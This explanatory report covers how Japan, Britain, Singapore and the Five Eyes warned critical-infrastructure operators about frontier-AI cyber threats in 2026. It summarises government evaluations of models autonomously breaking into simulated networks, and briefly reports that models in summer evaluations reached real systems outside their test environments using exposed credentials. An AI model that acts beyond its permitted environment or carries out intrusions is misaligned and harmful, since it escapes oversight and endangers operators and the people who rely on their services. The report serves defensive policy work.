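# How governments work with telecom operators, broadcasters and local authorities to protect critical infrastructure from misuse of frontier AI

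## What is being protected, what frontier models changed, and who is responsible

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would seriously harm daily life or the economy. Each government draws up its own list, and most lists include electricity, water, health care, banking, transport and communications. Nearly all of these services run on networked computers, so the companies and public bodies that provide them, usually called operators, have to keep attackers out. Governments have helped operators with this for decades.

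The help became more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them with little human guidance. It was a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time (called "high-performance AI" in Japanese official documents). Since then governments have been changing how they warn operators, what they demand of them and how fast they expect repairs.

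Telecom operators, broadcasters and local authorities each support people and services well beyond their own customers. A card payment, an ambulance dispatch and the remote control of a pumping station may all travel over the same telecom network, so an outage there disrupts other organisations too. Television and radio carry earthquake and flood warnings, and can still reach people when mobile networks are down or congested. Local authorities, from prefectures and counties down to villages, hold residents' addresses, tax files and welfare records, and run public services whose absence people notice within a day. In an emergency the three depend on one another. A town orders an evacuation, the broadcaster announces it and the mobile network sends it to phones, and a failure at any of the three can keep the order from reaching a household.

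Singapore's list of eleven critical sectors also includes info-communications, media and government. *Operators of critical services in S'pore must urgently raise defences* (Sun, 2026) reports that K. Shanmugam, the country's coordinating minister for national security, singled out telecoms as a "high-value target".

### Flaws, patches and break-ins

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use, such as a programming mistake in an operating system or a server that still has its factory password. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability, and it protects only the organisations that install it. Many operators test a patch first, because a bad one can stop the service it should protect. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published patch to find the flaw, and may use it before operators have installed the patch. A vulnerability that the software's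 maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, and no patch exists for it.

In an intrusion, an attacker gets into a network without permission, usually through one weak machine, and then moves on to others. Spies try to copy data for months without being noticed, so a telecom company may not know that one is in its network. Criminals often use ransomware, malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that nobody there can read them, and then demand payment for the key. Many of them copy the files first and threaten to publish them. A town hall hit by ransomware may be unable to issue certificates the next morning.

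Epoch AI, a research group, stresses in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are different skills. Finding one means reading code until a weakness turns up, while exploiting it means working out the exact inputs that will crash the machine or give control over it. An attacker needs both skills, and for most of the history of computing, exploitation took scarce experts a good deal of time. This gave defenders some extra time to patch, and many of them used it up by patching late.

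### Who does what

Most countries divide the defence among a national cyber agency, the ministries or regulators for each sector, and the operators. The national agency looks across all sectors, gathers intelligence about attackers and issues general warnings. A sector ministry or regulator knows one industry and holds the legal powers over it. The operators own the machines, and only they can patch or disconnect them.

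Japan shows the arrangement clearly. In July 2025, the government created the National Cybersecurity Office (NCO) out of an older cabinet centre to coordinate cyber defence across ministries. At the same time, it put the prime minister at the head of a cybersecurity headquarters on which every minister sits. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC; 総務省 in Japanese) is the sector ministry for telecoms, broadcasting and local government, which makes it the natural place to study all three. 総務省's *サイバーセキュリティ政策の動向* (2026), the cybersecurity section of MIC's annual white paper, describes how the cross-ministry and sector levels worked together in May 2026. The government first agreed on a package for all ministries, Project YATA-Shield. MIC's minister then called in representatives of telecom companies, broadcasters, governors, mayors and the postal service, and asked that senior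 managers take charge, assess vulnerabilities, apply patches quickly, and set aside the money and staff to do so.

Everything on that list is work for operators. The ministry can ask them to do it, and on some matters can order them to, but it does not run the servers. MIC also concedes in the white paper that companies and authorities outside the capital often lack the information and staff to protect themselves alone, so a request that a national telecom company can carry out may be beyond a small town.

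Singapore splits the work along similar lines. According to Sun, the Cyber Security Agency warned all companies on 15 April, the telecom regulator later sent its own advice to telecom companies, and Shanmugam told their boards that they could not leave the matter to the IT department. Britain's national agency is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence service GCHQ.

### What Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026

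Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but said it would not offer the model to the public. Selected companies and software maintainers got it first, to repair their own products. In the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic described a "striking leap" over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on many benchmarks. Anthropic researchers later explained the decision in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mythos Preview could find complex vulnerabilities, but they were most concerned that it could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one.

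Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and mostly supported Anthropic's claims about exploitation, which sceptics had suspected were marketing. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some commentators had called its equal, was about three months ahead. Part of the confusion arose because some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

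The evidence on vulnerability discovery is weaker. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. Mythos Preview may not account for all of that increase, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models with that budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier AI tools.

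The result on exploitation matters more to an operator. If an expert needs weeks to turn a flaw into an attack, the operator can tolerate the risk of waiting until the next maintenance window to install a patch. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency told companies in April that frontier models could cut this time from months to hours, and a maintenance schedule based on the old figure would then be too slow.

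### What tests of models have found

Evidence about AI-assisted attacks comes from tests of models, incidents in which the attacker's use of AI is confirmed, and incidents in which it is only suspected. It helps to distinguish these. Tests show what a model can do under the tester's conditions, but not how often anyone uses it that way. A jump in breach reports is evidence of damage, and the cause has to be established separately.

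The fullest early test is in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that examines frontier models. The test began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

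Such exercises test single skills. A real attack combines dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Performance was still improving at the token limit.

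Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates the computers that control physical machinery (operational technology). But this is only weak evidence that the model can't attack industrial systems, because it got stuck in the office part of the network.

The simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had gained access to them. AISI did not know whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

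Those results are now out of date. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber capability of frontier models was doubling every eight months. It cut that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded even that rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In May, it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

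AISI's results, published on 1 December 2026, support the trend. Over the summer and autumn, AISI had built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately plant any route to a break-in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with an unrelated technical fault stopping the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, the control, failed every time, so the range was not simply easy.

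Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, but it also gives several reasons for caution. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. A member of the public with the ordinary version of the model could not simply repeat the experiment on a real company.

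Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, also found limits when it gave GPT-6 Astra the task of finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% on easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% on hard ones, against 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. However, OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the company's risk level for models that can, among other things, attack hardened targets from start to finish given only a general goal.

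Safeguards protect operators only as long as attackers need the developer's service to use a model of this strength. Anyone can download an open-weight model, strip out its safeguards and run it privately, and the developer cannot recall it. In July AISI estimated that such models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that a Chinese model, open-weight since November, had caught up with Anthropic's best public model of June on three new cyber ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. If the lag holds, attackers will have a model about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, without safeguards, some time in 2027.

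Some incidents are hard to classify as either tests or attacks. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the test environment, with no criminal involved. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys that somebody had left exposed.

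### Attacks in which AI played a known part

The clearest case for critical infrastructure dates from August 2026, when five US agencies, including the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warned that hackers were attacking Siemens programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that open valves and run pumps. The targets included water, food, energy and chemical plants. The attackers looked for internet-accessible controllers that were out of date or poorly protected, and used AI to write the scripts that exploited them. Starks (2026), in *AI-fueled attacks pose 'active threat' to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn*, quotes a former CISA official who could not recall an earlier alert in which the agency described AI-written scripts aimed at industrial systems.

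Siemens was less alarmed. It said the alert described new techniques for exploiting possible configuration mistakes, not a new vulnerability in its controllers, and that it had not seen more attacks than usual. This is consistent with the agencies' point that AI reduces the skill and time an attacker needs. A plant that nobody attacked in 2025 because few people knew how its controllers worked is now less protected by their obscurity.

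Reports in the autumn shifted from AI-written scripts to tools that run most of an attack themselves. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, describes the tools as software for authorised security testing that attackers had repurposed and combined with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent, ARTEX, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has said that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The tools work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run.

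On 5 December, the FBI warned in a public notice that autonomous tools had been attacking government bodies, law enforcement and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, automating every step from the first scan of a target to the theft of data. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the notice widened a 13 November alert about ARTEX to cover all such tools. The FBI named no victims, but it said the attacks chain several small configuration mistakes together until they reach administrator control. A mistake that looks harmless in an audit may therefore be part of a working attack.

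These agencies see incident data that outsiders do not, and their descriptions agree. The public has no count of incidents, however, so "a marked rise" could mean dozens or thousands, and nobody outside the agencies can work out what share of all attacks now involves AI.

### Attacks in which AI is suspected, or absent

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is more than seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many people think AI is behind much of the increase, and the timing fits the rise that the NCSC dates from September. But the figure doesn't show what methods the attackers used. A single break-in at a company that stores data for many clients can also lead to many reports, and breaches often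 come to light well after the attack. Until somebody publishes an analysis of the individual cases, the reports are good evidence that more Japanese organisations are suffering break-ins, but only weak evidence about why.

Linking the 2025 attacks on Singapore's four major telecom companies to frontier AI would be the opposite error. Sun describes no role for AI in those intrusions, which were carried out by a cyberespionage group known as UNC3886 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It is an easy mistake to make, because Shanmugam brought up the group in May 2026 while warning that the most capable and best-funded attackers will be the quickest to adopt advanced AI. The case shows that determined spies could get into telecom networks without help from a frontier model, so a defence aimed only at AI-driven attacks would have missed them.

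### Faster and cheaper, or new in kind?

Throughout 2026, British officials have held that AI has made attacks faster and cheaper but has not created new kinds of attack, and that organisations that carry out familiar security measures well will stop most of them. The NCSC judged in its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), that AI was unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase the speed and scale of their work. After looking at the autumn's incidents, it said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Good practice includes installing updates, restricting who can log in to what, configuring systems securely and keeping logs.

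Much of the record supports this. The controllers in the August attacks were reachable from the internet and either out of date or poorly protected, the FBI describes chains of misconfigurations, and the models that strayed in the summer mostly got in by basic means. As the former CISA official pointed out, the August alert recommended traditional measures and did not tell defenders to use AI. In Japan, 坂本 (Sakamoto, 2026) similarly concluded in May, in *今話題の Claude Mythos 騒動をまとめる*, an analysis for the Daiwa Institute of Research, that companies need to change their attitude and move faster, but that the essential measures have not changed. Sakamoto also reports doubts about Mythos Preview itself, noting that perhaps only a few of the thousands of flaws it reportedly found matter and that people had already misused earlier Claude models for attacks.

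Until recently, sceptics could also point out that the feared rise in attacks had not happened. Martin reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Even then, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, experts had not yet seen exploitation grow as much as the number of known flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted incidents. The sceptics' argument is now much weaker, although this rise may still be small compared with the number of newly discovered vulnerabilities.

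There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the NCSC's reassurance, several of which come from the agency itself. The reassurance covers only the attacks the agency has seen, so it would leave out a quiet attack that succeeded. Current tools are noisy and so easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that later ones may prioritise stealth.

The familiar measures also take more work now. Horne noted that large technology companies fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on a great many servers, had patched more than a thousand in one month. The advice to install updates promptly has not changed in ten years, but following it is a much bigger job for a telecom company that has to test each change on live equipment, and may be impossible for a town with hardly any technical staff. In *Cyber chief* (2026),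 the NCSC blames years of underinvestment for much of this exposure and expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. American water plants have already faced such attacks, going by the August alert.

Some flaws have no patch. According to the Daiwa analysis, an operator can then filter suspicious traffic, disconnect the system or endure, and none of these is a complete answer. The Zero Energy range had stronger controls than the earlier ranges and nobody had planted a way in, yet two models found one every time. The test had no defenders on watch, so it does not show that a well-run network would fall, only that decent controls may no longer be enough without monitoring. The NCSC responded on the day of publication with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and told organisations to reassess their resilience now,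 according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The NCSC's tone was noticeably sharper than a week earlier.

Speed is the last difficulty, and perhaps the most serious. An attack that goes from first scan to stolen data without a human decision can be over before anyone reads an alert. The FBI now wants basic containment, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, to happen automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards. Few organisations would have called that ordinary good practice in 2025. It is also risky for an operator whose service people depend on, because an automatic system that wrongly isolates a telephone exchange would itself cause an outage. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can,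 and that attackers have the advantage for now.

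## How a government warning reaches operators

On 12 May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told her ministers to put cybersecurity measures in place as soon as possible. Jiji Press' *Japan’s Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures* (2026) reports that she asked Hisashi Matsumoto, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, to compile them. The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, had already arranged a working group for the financial sector, made up of financial institutions, technology companies and Anthropic's Japanese arm, which was due to start on 14 May.

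The ministries adopted a package, which the government called Project YATA-Shield, on 18 May at their first joint meeting on the subject. It covers operators in 15 sectors, including telecoms, finance and medicine, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure*. YATA stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and also alludes to the Yata no Kagami, a sacred mirror, because the government wants people to see the threat accurately before they respond.

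*対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, a set of slides from Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省), lists nine measures. Five deal with finding and fixing flaws, for instance by working more closely with foreign governments and large technology companies. Under the other four, the government would warn operators, try out measures in finance before extending them to other sectors, train staff and protect its own systems.

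Three notices accompanied the package. One asked software vendors to use AI to look for flaws and to get patches to customers early. Another told government bodies to tighten their security and expect audits. The third, which had the longest route to its recipients, went to operators.

### What the notice asks for

The notice to operators is *AI性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026). The NCO (内閣官房国家サイバー統括室) issued it jointly with eight other bodies, including the police, MIC and the ministries for health, industry and land. They addressed it to critical infrastructure operators, local authorities, defence contractors, companies designated under Japan's economic security law, and the associations that operators have formed, which also pass such warnings on.

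The government first asks executives to treat cybersecurity as a necessary investment, decide how the organisation will handle its risks, assign money and people, and check that the work gets done. An IT department cannot do most of this itself. For example, it can recommend taking a billing system offline for a day to install a patch, but a senior manager has to decide whether the resulting complaints are acceptable.

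The NCO then recommends basic measures. Operators should know what equipment and software they have, control who can log in, keep backups, monitor their systems and plan for incidents, including those that begin at a supplier. Little of this is specific to AI. In support, the NCO cites AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview, along with American advice on isolating and restoring systems.

The part on vulnerabilities is more closely tied to frontier models. The government expects vendors to find and fix flaws faster, and attackers to exploit them sooner. It therefore asks operators to review known vulnerabilities they have not fixed, track new ones, and quickly install patches or reduce the risk in other ways. Operators may learn of many flaws at once, so they should rank them by the damage they could do, how likely attackers are to use them, and how a repair would affect the service. The NCO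 also recommends settling in advance who makes these decisions.

Finally, operators should report incidents, and even signs of one, to the NCO through their sector ministry, and should consult the police as well.

The Japanese wording varies in strength. For most of these measures the government uses a polite request, *onegai shimasu*. It "recommends" more ambitious steps, such as actively hunting for intruders, using AI in defence and moving to "zero trust", a design in which a system verifies every access, even from inside the network. It only invites operators to consider its training courses. It sets no specific deadline for installing a patch, so an operator that takes three weeks could still claim to have acted promptly.

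### From ministries to operators

MIC held its meeting three days later, on 21 May. Jiji Press' *Japan Raises Concerns over Advanced AI, Urges Measures* lists representatives of the Telecommunications Carriers Association, the Japan Commercial Broadcasters Association, the public broadcaster NHK, Japan Post and the National Governors' Association among the attendees. The minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, asked them to do more to prevent service disruptions and information leaks. The warning reached NHK and Japan Post directly as operators of their own services, while the associations had to pass it on to their members.

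Water utilities got the same notice by a longer route. The land ministry (国土交通省), which oversees water supply, sent out *AI性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026) on 25 May, a week after the joint notice. It went through the ministry's regional bureaus to prefectural governors and to the utilities that the minister licenses. The ministry asked the prefectures to inform the utilities that governors license. Kashiwa, a city near Tokyo, has copies of the documents on its website, so they evidently reached at least one local authority.

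The ministry forwarded the notice and added its own guidance. 国土交通省's supplement, *「AI性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の実施について（重要インフラ事業者等に対する注意喚起）」に係る補足説明* (2026), explained to water managers where to find help choosing a company to test their systems, what zero trust means and which existing procedure to use for reporting an incident. On 28 May the ministry produced slides that broke the basic measures into nine items, with examples of each, and included a warning that a network is not necessarily safe just because it has no connection to the internet. This guidance is probably more useful to a small waterworks than the original three-page notice.

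On 4 August, Hayashi wrote to every governor and mayor (総務省, 2026). His request in May had gone through the representatives of three associations, for governors, city mayors, and towns and villages. He now asked each governor and mayor to take the lead and find the money and staff, both to deal with the AI threat and to check the safety of the systems and equipment they buy. He also listed the support that MIC was preparing.

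The letter does not include a reason for approaching them again. MIC may have doubted that the May request had reached everyone, or it may have chosen the timing because the letter includes a request for money and Japanese local authorities prepare the next year's budget in the autumn. Governors and mayors also had other worries, including an earthquake that had struck Kumamoto a week earlier, for which Hayashi offered condolences at the start.

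### Which parts are law

The joint notice creates no legal duties, but some of what it covers was already compulsory. In its message of 25 May, the land ministry told water utilities to keep complying with the technical standards under the Waterworks Act, but only asked them to do the rest. The supplement identifies the binding rule as a ministerial ordinance that requires waterworks to have the necessary cybersecurity measures for the computers that run them. The notice does not change that ordinance, although an inspector might later refer to the notice when judging which measures were "necessary".

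The supplement also reminds executives that they can be personally liable. A company may claim compensation from executives who approve security arrangements too weak for its size and business if it then suffers damage from a leak or loss of data. It may also do so if the arrangements were adequate but nobody followed them, and the executives let this continue for a long time when they knew or should have known about it. Outsiders harmed by a leak can also claim if the executives acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. These rules are about companies, and municipalities run most Japanese waterworks, so the rules probably matter more to a telecom director than to the head of a town's water department.

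In May the government asked everyone to report, and the law now requires some operators to do so. According to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), since 1 October designated operators have had to notify the government about certain systems and report qualifying incidents affecting them. The request still applies to everyone else.

An operator that ignored the advice on zero trust broke no rule, but a waterworks with no protection on its control computers was already breaking one before the government knew about Mythos Preview. A manager who read only the joint notice could easily miss this difference, so a sector ministry has good reason to explain it.

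### Letters straight to operators

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, sent operators a one-page letter on 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. In the letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Ofcom's head of infrastructure and connectivity asked them to assess the risks from frontier models and take action "in line with your security duties" (Black, 2026). She expected them to follow the NCSC's advice and its Cyber Assessment Framework, a standard method for judging how well an organisation protects an essential service.

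The letter contains no new rules either, but "operator of an essential service" is a legal category, and Ofcom can enforce the security duties that come with it. The week before, two government ministers had published an open letter to business leaders, which any company could assume was meant for others. It was harder to assume that about a letter from the company's own regulator, especially as Black promised that Ofcom would be in touch to "take stock of progress" and see where more was needed.

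Singapore aimed its warning at more senior people. On 5 May the minister for digital development told parliament that the Cyber Security Agency would write that day to the boards and senior leaders of all owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems on which essential services depend. The agency would ask them to review their cyber risk in light of AI-enabled threats. In the same answer, the minister said that organisations should update their risk assessments, find out what systems they have, patch faster, monitor continuously, control their own use of AI, and use AI in defence (MDDI, 2026).

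The minister also said that the Cybersecurity Act lets the agency direct operators to act and enforce those directions. A board that receives a request from the agency therefore knows that an order could follow. Singapore was able to issue a general warning without having tried Mythos Preview. The minister said the government had no access to the model and was relying on published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with AI companies.

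At the other extreme, some warnings go to nobody in particular. On 22 June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published a joint statement. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) is addressed to "leaders", mostly meaning boards and executives, in any industry and any country. The six signatories warned that within months, not years, frontier models would exceed industry's current expectations. They conceded that their advice was not new, but urged leaders to cut unnecessary connections to the internet, patch faster, deal with systems that no longer receive updates, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for incidents.

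Nobody is required to respond to such a statement, and no agency promised to check on anyone. It may still help people argue for better security. For example, a security manager who has been refused money can show the board that six agency heads agree with the request. National agencies can also build on the statement. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) did so two days later, when it gave Canadian organisations a more concrete list of measures, including storing logs centrally and separating key systems. It also asked them to report suspected incidents as soon as possible.

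### Relay or direct letter

The four warnings differ in timing, in whom they reached and in what stood behind them.

| Warning | Days after 7 April | Recipients | Legal backing | Promised follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's letter | 14 | Operators of essential services under Ofcom | Existing security duties | Ofcom takes stock of progress |
| Singapore's letter | 28 | Boards of all critical information infrastructure owners | Power to direct and enforce | Agency reviews standards and obligations |
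| Japan's joint notice | 41 | Operators in 15 sectors, via ministries and associations | None of its own; sector laws apply | Checks through ministries |
| Five Eyes statement | 76 | Leaders in general | None | None |

The relay explains only a little of Japan's apparent slowness. Forty-one days passed before there was a joint notice to relay. After that, MIC took three days to call in its sectors, and the land ministry took seven to write to water utilities. How long the associations and prefectures then took is not public. A few extra days hardly matter for a request to review next year's security budget, but any route that relies on several people to pass on a message is probably too slow for an alert about a flaw that attackers are already using.

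Reach is more complicated. A relay loses some operators at each link, and a simple multiplication shows how the losses add up:

share reached and acting = share who are members × share of notices forwarded × share acted on

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of a sector's operators belong to the association, a warning reaches 80% of those members, and half of the members who receive it act on it. Then 36% of the sector's operators act on the warning (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36). Another link, such as a prefecture that forwards 80% of the warnings it receives, would lower that share to about 29%.

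A direct letter that reached every operator would remove the first two losses. But operators may take a message more seriously when it comes from people who know their equipment and explain what to do first. In this example, if half the operators acted on the letter, the relay would do better as long as more than about 69% of the members who received the notice acted on it (0.5 ÷ 0.72).

The sum also gives every operator equal weight, but those outside an association are likely to be small and short of staff, and so to need the most help. This is less of a problem for local authorities, because the three associations together cover governors, city mayors and the heads of towns and villages. A direct letter also misses some organisations, because it goes only to those on the sender's list. Ofcom's letter, for example, did not help English councils, which Ofcom does not supervise.

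Direct letters are clearly better for accountability. If an association forwards a notice and a member ignores it, the association has no power to act, and the ministry may never find out. Japan had a more basic problem, which the lawyers 清水 (Shimizu) and 石川 (Ishikawa) explain in a September 2026 newsletter. The national action plan listed the sectors it covered but did not name the individual operators. Without a list of names, a ministry cannot work out what share of operators has received a warning, let alone acted on it. On 31 July the government adopted a new standard under which ministries identify the operators concerned, and the lawyers expect them to do so by name.

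Proof of receipt is limited on both routes, since neither Ofcom's letter nor the Japanese notice includes a request for confirmation. Still, a regulator that writes directly has a record of what it sent, to whom and when. After a serious breach, that record would make it hard for executives to argue that nobody had warned them, and what they knew or should have known can matter under the liability rules in the water supplement. If the warning went through an association, the ministry would first have to show that the association had passed it on.

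MIC used both routes for local authorities, going through the associations in May and sending a personal letter in August. This seems sensible, because if the relay reaches 72% of authorities, as in the example, and a later letter reaches 90% of the rest, only about 3% would not receive the warning. But if the share of recipients who act stayed at 0.5, no more than half of all authorities would act. Neither route does much to raise that share unless somebody checks whether authorities have acted.

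### Did the warnings change anything?

In its May notice, the Japanese government said it would confirm through ministries and other bodies whether operators had carried out the basic measures, and asked them to cooperate. It does not appear to have published any results, and Black's letter does not commit Ofcom to publishing its findings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many operators appointed a responsible executive, closed old vulnerabilities or shortened their patching times because of a warning.

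In the autumn, intruders got into the systems of dozens of Japanese companies and government agencies and took client data. On 6 November the government announced an emergency package worth 10 billion yen ($63 million). ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026) reports that it includes a "cyber rescue team" to help companies in the first hours after an attack, and another team to strengthen weak companies before they are attacked. Takaichi again urged agencies and companies to prepare better, six months after her first instruction.

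The autumn attacks show that many organisations were still easy to break into, but they do not show that the May warning failed. The warning was addressed to critical infrastructure operators, and many of the victims may not have been operators. Some operators may also have avoided a break-in by following it, and nobody counts unsuccessful attacks.

MIC's own warnings became more specific as the number of breaches grew. The ministry issued one on 9 October about preventing leaks, and on 13 October it passed on another from NICT, a national research institute for communications technology. NICT had found that some of the leaks happened because attackers were studying publicly available Android apps to learn how the servers behind them worked, then exploiting flaws in those servers. NICT told companies to search their access logs for signs of a break-in, check the servers for certain kinds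 of flaw and restrict unnecessary access in the meantime. A company can complete these steps in days, and a ministry can check whether it has done so much more easily than it can check a general instruction to "strengthen basic measures".

Regular external scans could provide some of the missing evidence. A government could count the operators' internet-facing machines with a known, unpatched flaw before a warning and again a month later. This would show whether the number had changed, but the government would still have to separate the warning's effect from that of news reports and ordinary maintenance. Singapore's minister told parliament in May that the agency already monitors attack surfaces in this way. No such before-and-after comparison seems to be public in Singapore or Japan.

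Both countries have also been turning more of their requests into rules. In July Singapore presented a revised code that requires boards to keep a documented cyber resilience plan and review it at least once a year, Computer Weekly reports. The agency was already reviewing its standards when it sent the letters, so the revised code does not prove that they had been ignored. Japan's reporting duty comes from a law passed in 2025, and its draft standard for critical infrastructure was open for public comment in April, before the joint notice.

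On 19 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *通信のサイバー防御、総務省が論点整理案 楽天モバイル・LINEヤフーは制度化を要望* (2026), MIC officials gave an expert panel a draft that would use regulation to ensure large telecom companies take security measures, and would offer support to smaller ones. Two of the large companies, Rakuten Mobile and LY Corporation, which runs the messaging app LINE, had asked for formal rules. They may have done so because a company that spends heavily on security at a minister's request has to compete with others that don't.

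## Industry associations and the exchange of incident reports

Governments sent the warnings of May 2026 to operators, but reports of attacks have to come from the operators, because the victim is usually the first to see a new method. Other operators can prepare for it only if the victim tells somebody. Much of this information is shared through organizations that the operators set up.

### Associations and information-sharing centres

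An industry association represents one sector's operators to government. It lobbies, sends people to expert panels and lets a minister reach hundreds of companies through one contact. In 2024 a government panel did preparatory work for Japan's cyber response law. One member was a vice-president of the telecom group NTT, an adviser to the Telecommunications Carriers Association and a director of ICT-ISAC, the sector's information-sharing centre. The National Cybersecurity Office lists all three posts in its outline of the law, *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025).

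Associations also pass on notices, as they did in May, and many write guidelines that turn general rules into instructions for their sector's equipment. Ministries sometimes make more specific requests. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) says it asked industry bodies in September 2025 to promote DMARC, a method of detecting emails with a forged sender address.

An information-sharing centre, usually called an ISAC, has a narrower job than an industry association: its members exchange technical traces of attacks, known as indicators, such as the address of an attacker's server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. An association wants every company in the sector to join, but an ISAC needs members who will tell their competitors when they have been hacked. Equipment makers and security firms are also useful to an ISAC because they see attacks on many customers,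 although they operate no critical infrastructure. An engineer may be willing to describe an intrusion to an engineer at a rival company, but much less willing if the account could end up in a lobbying paper. MIC invited both associations and ISACs to its meeting on 21 May.

### The path of one report

Each critical sector in Japan has a liaison body, called a CEPTOAR (capability for engineering of protection, technical operation, analysis and response), for contact with the government about incidents. A CEPTOAR is more a role than a separate organisation, and an existing association often provides the staff. According to a footnote to the NCO's May notice, operators normally send reports through the sector ministry and the CEPTOAR to the Cabinet Secretariat, where the NCO sits. Information for operators comes back the same way.

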